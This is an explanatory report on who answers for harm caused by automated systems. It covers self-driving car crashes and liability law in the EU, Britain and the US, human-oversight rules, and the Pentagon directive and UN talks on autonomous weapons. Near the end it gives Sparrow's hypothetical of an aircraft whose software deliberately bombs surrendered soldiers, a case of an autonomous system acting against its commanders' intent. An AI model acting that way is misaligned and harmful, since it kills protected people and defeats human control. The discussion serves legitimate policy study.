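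Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* adds that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The company settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

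### Whether the blame was misplaced

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, even though that person had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so operators misjudged the level by inferring it from another tank. Newspapers blamed human error. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of those accidents only after months of inquiries had traced them to the software, and the blame fell on the manufacturer.

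The Tempe crash fits her argument only partly. Vasquez could have braked, and Uber had forbidden operators to use their phones. But Uber had made a lapse more likely and more dangerous by giving Vasquez a task that people do badly, as the experiments on radar operators and cockpit monitoring showed, and by removing two safeguards, the second operator and the Volvo's automatic braking. The criminal case dealt only with her lapse, for which she was responsible, and not with Uber's part in it.

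Even when a car has no driver, the blame can fall on someone other than the company. It could fall on a remote helper, such as the one in Michigan who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. Elish also points to other road users. Google blamed human drivers for nearly all of its test cars' collisions, many of which were rear-end crashes, but the cars' unusual caution may have surprised the drivers behind them. Uber's record looks similar. Its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the car from behind.

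Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability. The public may blame a remote helper for a crash, but the helper's employer will usually have to pay.

### What a victim has to prove

The law offers three main ways to hold someone responsible for an injury by a commercial system.

| Route | What must be proved | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody was careless, and this caused the injury | The careless person's employer or its insurer |
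| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The manufacturer |
| Duties on a licensed company | The company broke a duty, which the regulator has to show | The company, though a penalty doesn't necessarily go to the victim |

On each route, most of the evidence is on the company's computers. Uber gave the NTSB a detailed record of the crash, but American law bars NTSB reports from lawsuits for damages. A family that sues must therefore get the underlying data through the court and pay experts to interpret it.

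Regulators can demand data more easily than most victims can, but they mainly aim to change how the company behaves. The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid, for example, did not compensate a customer who had left without medicine.

### Defective software in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring a claim over faulty software. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, so two trucks in the same fleet may fall under different laws.

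The directive published by the Council of the European Union (2024) counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may reasonably expect, and the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Makers must also plan for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. If a crash like the one in Tempe came under the directive, that requirement would make it hard for the company to blame everything on a distracted operator.

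Under the old rules, manufacturers could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or connected services that the manufacturer controls, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

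A victim with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, since raw lidar data would be of little use to most victims. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

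The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, it can presume the defect, the causal link or both if these would be excessively difficult to prove but the victim shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property, but not purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. A pedestrian hit by a delivery drone could therefore claim under it, but a shopper whom a cashierless shop charged for something they didn't take could not, nor could most people whom face recognition wrongly identified as thieves. They would need other laws, such as consumer or data protection law. The directive also excludes property used only for work, so a warehouse could not use it to claim for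 a forklift crushed by a robot.

### Licensed companies in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes named companies responsible for driverless vehicles. The government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. This operator would be most directly responsible for remote helpers. Both companies must be financially sound, which matters if they have to pay penalties or damages.

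Some vehicles will drive themselves for only part of a trip, with a qualified person in the driver's seat. The part of the Act entitled *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use* (2024) protects this person from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself. The person must still be ready to take over when the vehicle signals, and must deal with things like insurance and children's seat belts. This partly answers Elish's concern, because the law states in advance when the person is no longer responsible for the driving.

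The Act also lets the regulator demand data and inspect remote operation centres. The explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe new criminal offences for companies that mislead it about safety or withhold information. The regulator can also fine a company and order it to put things right. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it can issue notices even when road users have suffered only "inconvenience" or "annoyance". A company whose taxis blocked a city's junctions might therefore face action even if nobody was hurt.

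Most of the UK's self-driving regime is not yet in force. Permits for driverless passenger services became available in May 2026, and from 7 January 2027 companies may not market a vehicle as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has approved it as such, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A consultation on the safety principles closed in September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation, including authorisation.

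### Traffic tickets without a driver

The United States has no national licence of this kind, so the states decide most questions of responsibility. In California, police used to have no one to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company. The notice goes to the state's motor vehicle department, which can restrict the company's fleet. It also creates a record of violations, but it is not a fine and doesn't compensate anyone.

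Injured people mostly rely on state laws about negligence and defective products. In many states, a victim who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a safer design was feasible, which can require expensive experts.

Congress has been trying to write national rules for years. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. Under a bill with the same name introduced in 2026, companies would prepare a safety case for their driving software. It could be useful evidence in court, but it wouldn't by itself determine who pays.

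### Which systems the EU's oversight rule covers

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent errors by requiring human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias, override their output and stop them safely.

Face recognition against a watch list is the clearest case among the commercial systems in shops. At least two trained people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, much as they do at Foodstuffs in New Zealand. European data-protection law may forbid shops from using such a system at all. Amazon says Just Walk Out uses no biometric information, so it probably falls outside this category.

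Warehouse software that monitors workers' performance can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, while robot arms fall mainly under machinery rules. Driverless vehicles and drones have their own EU safety laws, and Article 14 of the Act, which requires human oversight, doesn't apply to them directly.

The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as face recognition and monitoring workers, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A shop in the EU can therefore run face recognition for another year without having to meet Article 14.

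### Crash reports and insurance

Companies in the United States must report serious crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, which publishes much of the data. The reports can help a victim show that a company knew about a recurring fault. But they don't include the total distance each fleet has driven, so they can't show which company has the lowest crash rate.

Under Britain's Act, inspectors will separately investigate serious incidents to learn how to prevent them, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. This may encourage staff to speak openly, but victims will still need another way to get compensation.

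Insurance is often the fastest way to compensate victims. A British law from 2018 requires the insurer of an approved automated vehicle to compensate people injured by the vehicle while it is driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from the company responsible. This spares the victim of a truck accident a technical dispute between the manufacturer, the software developer and the haulier. In the United States, most interstate hauliers must have at least $750,000 of liability cover, which may not be enough for a single catastrophic injury.

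Insurance can also reward safer driving. Suppose a driverless truck covers 200,000 miles a year and causes one injury claim per million miles, at an average cost of $300,000. Its claims cost $60,000 a year, and software that halves the number of claims saves $30,000. But the premium for a new system is hard to set. Even if the system has had no claims in 440,000 miles, its true rate could be as high as seven per million miles, or $420,000 per truck a year. An insurer might therefore charge a safe company too much or a dangerous one too little until the trucks have driven much further.

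### When a truck gets the wrong answer

Suppose a driverless truck stops at a lane closure and prompts its remote helper to check whether the closed lane is clear of workers. The helper misreads the images and answers "Yes". The truck drives into the lane and breaks a road worker's leg.

If this happens in an EU country with a truck that went on sale in 2027, the worker can sue the manufacturer over a defective product. The company may argue that the helper's advice is a service, which the directive doesn't cover as such. The worker could reply that the truck can't get past such closures without the advice, making it a connected service and so part of the product. The directive's examples are all automated services, such as live traffic data, so it is unclear whether a court would accept this argument for advice from a person.

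The worker could argue more strongly that the truck should have detected a person in front of it and stopped, whatever the helper had answered. The truck's logs would show what its sensors detected, and the court could presume a defect if the company withheld them. But if a barrier hid the worker from the sensors, the truck may not have been defective. The worker would then have to prove under national law that the helper was careless, or rely on the country's rules for traffic accidents.

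In Britain, once the government has authorised the truck, the worker can claim from its insurer by showing that the truck caused the injury while driving itself. The worker doesn't have to prove a defect or a careless answer. The insurer, the developer and the licensed operator can argue later about who bears the cost. If the helper had been steering, the truck would not have been driving itself, and the worker might have to prove that the helper drove carelessly.

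The regulator could separately examine the operator's training and staffing, and suspend the truck's authorisation if it was no longer safe. The helper's position is less clear. The Act's protection from prosecution covers a person in the vehicle, so it doesn't cover a helper in a remote office, although one who only gave advice may not have committed a driving offence.

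## Rules on human judgment in weapons

The law of war mainly governs how an attacker decides whether to attack. An attack can kill civilians without breaking that law, and their families may have no claim against anyone, whereas a road worker injured by a driverless truck can claim damages.

### What an attacker must judge before launch

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that attackers who use autonomous weapons already have three duties. They must distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction), avoid disproportionate harm to civilians (proportionality) and take feasible steps to protect them (precautions).

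Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The protocol's precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts the three basic duties.

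A pilot who watches until impact can keep making these judgments during the attack. If nobody can intervene after launch, people have to make all of them beforehand.

| Duty | If a person can still intervene | If nobody can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Check the target just before impact | Choose a type of target and an area where nearly everything that matches is military |
| Proportionality | Compare the expected harm with the advantage at that moment | Make sure that no strike the weapon could carry out would be excessive |
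| Precautions | Call off the attack if civilians appear | Limit the area and time, and set conditions under which the weapon must abort |

Suppose a commander wants a drone to destroy an ammunition truck that will stop beside a market at an unknown time between 2 am and 8 am. A strike would kill about 2 civilians before the market opens at 7 and about 40 afterwards. If all arrival times are equally likely, the expected number of deaths is

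(5 × 2 + 1 × 40) / 6 ≈ 8.

The law sets no limit on the number of deaths, but suppose the truck is important enough to justify 10 deaths but not 40. The average number of deaths then looks acceptable, although a strike at 7:30 would be unlawful. A pilot could see the crowd and turn away. Without a pilot, the commander has to end the drone's search at 7 and accept a one-in-six chance of missing the truck.

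Software may be able to count the people in a picture and abort an attack. Determining how many deaths would be excessive is much harder for it, because that depends on facts outside the picture, such as whether the enemy has other ammunition.

### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's policy is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it, as with Patriot in automatic mode.

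A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so weapons with terminal guidance are normally semi-autonomous. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but specifying only a model of tank is too general. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for any propane tank at a petrol station, as Ukrainian officials believe, it was autonomous by this definition.

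Designers of both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve or watch each attack. A commander might exercise enough judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch. The phrase can therefore cover both a ship's gun that must fire within seconds and a strike that staff have planned for weeks, but outsiders can't easily show that anyone has breached it. In September 2025, 42 states called instead for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, but that phrase also needs a definition, though it sounds stricter.

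Most new autonomous weapons need a senior review, with approval from three top officials before formal development and from three again before the weapon enters service. The officials check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop the attack or ask the operator for input. A drone that has lost its radio link can't ask, so it would have to stop the attack. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or setting requires a new review.

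Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and retest it after software changes. They must also show that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but the directive, like Aurora's published safety report, gives no number for what is acceptable.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

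- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if their targets are objects rather than people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't remove the separate duty to test the weapon.

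The directive sets out procedures and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon has rarely disclosed how it uses the review. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed a review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the risks.

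The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026, and the 2023 text is the latest known version.

Senator Ruben Gallego criticized the order, warning that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also suggested that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should treat the software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear how far it covers a program like Maven.

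### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's reply

Companies that supply AI to the armed forces can set their own limits on its use. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon insisted on using commercial AI regardless of suppliers' policies, as long as it followed American law, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026).

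Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough". A source close to the company said the models behave unpredictably in new situations (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). In a weapon, this could cause friendly fire, a failed mission or unintended escalation.

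The Pentagon said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". An official told Axios that it wasn't practical to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic. The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limit. The Pentagon argues that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how to fight within the law. But the law restricts the Pentagon little here, since the directive bans no type of weapon and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

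Anthropic's limit is weak in a different way, because it applies only to Anthropic's products. According to the same official, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop their usual restrictions for Pentagon work. Anthropic's technical objection would also no longer apply if its models became reliable enough.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and barred it from military contracts. The label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026). Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on free-speech grounds (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That court doesn't hear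 appeals from Lin's, so its ruling did not directly overturn hers.

The dispute was still going on in late October. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reported that 17 former officials from both parties had asked the court to reconsider its decision. They warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

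### The text of 4 September

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the agreed elements require human judgment and control, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. The elements also include measures on risk reduction and accountability.

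On the last day, In den Bosch had explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. A manufacturer couldn't avoid it by saying that a drone is mainly for surveillance. As in the American directive, a weapon falls outside the definition if people have chosen a particular group of targets, but not if they have only specified a type of target.

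Countries accepted this text partly because it commits them to little. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the word "must" covers only duties a state already has, and that human control need not be constant or direct. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. Critics object that the text lacks safeguards on traceability, predictability and reliability, and leaves out software that proposes targets, such as the software Israel has used in Gaza (HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*).

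### Two more years of talks

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, kept out observers including the European Union and blocked formal negotiations all week. Delegates talked informally and announced a deal at 4:30 am on 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028. It will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, Anews reports.

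The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted immediate negotiations on a binding treaty. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricting the rest. The table compares the likely effect of this proposal with that of the American directive.

| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle a person has picked | No senior review | Probably not covered |
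| Ship's gun that fires at missiles under supervision | No senior review | Restricted |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Senior review | Restricted, or banned if unpredictable |
| Drone that searches an area for soldiers | Senior review | Banned |

The United States proposed five more years of work on non-binding rules instead of a treaty. It argued that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, and that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratify it. According to Actualno, a Bulgarian outlet relaying Newsweek, the United States further argued that weapons with autonomous functions can pose less risk to civilians than weapons without them.

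This is plausible where a drone replaces artillery fire. But the Red Cross proposal would still allow such a drone to attack vehicles, so the argument is stronger against a total ban. Rules that governments can update quickly are also easy to loosen.

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Russia could then call a preset search area sufficient human control, and other states would have no agreed standard for judging that claim.

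Campaigners reply that delay favours the countries already developing these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty before armies come to depend on the technology. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said countries can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to RBC-Ukraine. The ICRC says 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported negotiations in October.

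Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, where Russia has no veto, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the countries that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia joined the earlier two.

### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Under existing law or any new treaty, somebody must answer for violations. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody to fairly blame for what a truly autonomous weapon does. He imagines an aircraft whose software deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army about its limits, and they couldn't predict what a machine that learns from experience would choose to do. The commander didn't order the killing and couldn't control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer.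 Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons is unethical.

One reply relies on command responsibility. Commanders are already liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. But this doctrine assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and software has no criminal intent. Extending it to cover every malfunction would put commanders in the position of Elish's operators, who take the blame for systems that other people built.

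A state must also make reparation when its armed forces break the law of war, even if no individual is guilty. This could compensate victims without anyone having to find a culprit, but sovereign immunity usually prevents them from suing a foreign state, so they depend on governments to press the claim. State responsibility also doesn't meet Sparrow's demand for a person who deserves the blame.

The most convincing reply is that the person who decides to deploy the weapon is responsible for what it does. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If it scans 2,000 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. A commander who knows these figures and launches the drone anyway can't blame the software. If nobody knows how the drone will behave, launching it is reckless in itself.

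In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons to engineering projects, for which society sets a tolerable rate of failure. On their account, officials are responsible for the rate they set, engineers for meeting it and soldiers for using the weapon as intended.

Sparrow could answer that these people are responsible for taking a risk, not for the killing itself. If they all took reasonable care and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, no one is to blame for the deaths. But the same can happen when people make the decision. American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Sparrow's argument is therefore stronger against future machines that make their own plans than against today's drones, whose targets and limits people still set.

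Even with today's drones, a commander who was merely careless may escape conviction, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. When programmers, testers, officials and commanders share the decision, it is even harder to prove what any one of them knew.

### The records an investigation would need

To show what these people knew, investigators would need records from before the launch:

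- the exact software version, the types of target it could attack and its confidence threshold
- the area and time limits, and who set them
- the intelligence about civilians in the area, with its date
- the test results, known faults and legal review
- the name of the person who authorised the launch, and any warnings that person received

Investigators would also need the drone's record of the attack, including its sensor data, its position, how it classified the target and when it lost contact. This record may not survive, but the armed force can keep everything on the list above at its base. Without those files, investigators may be unable to tell a software fault from a badly chosen search area.

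Directive 3000.09 calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit, but it doesn't specify what a weapon must record during an attack or how long anyone must keep the data.
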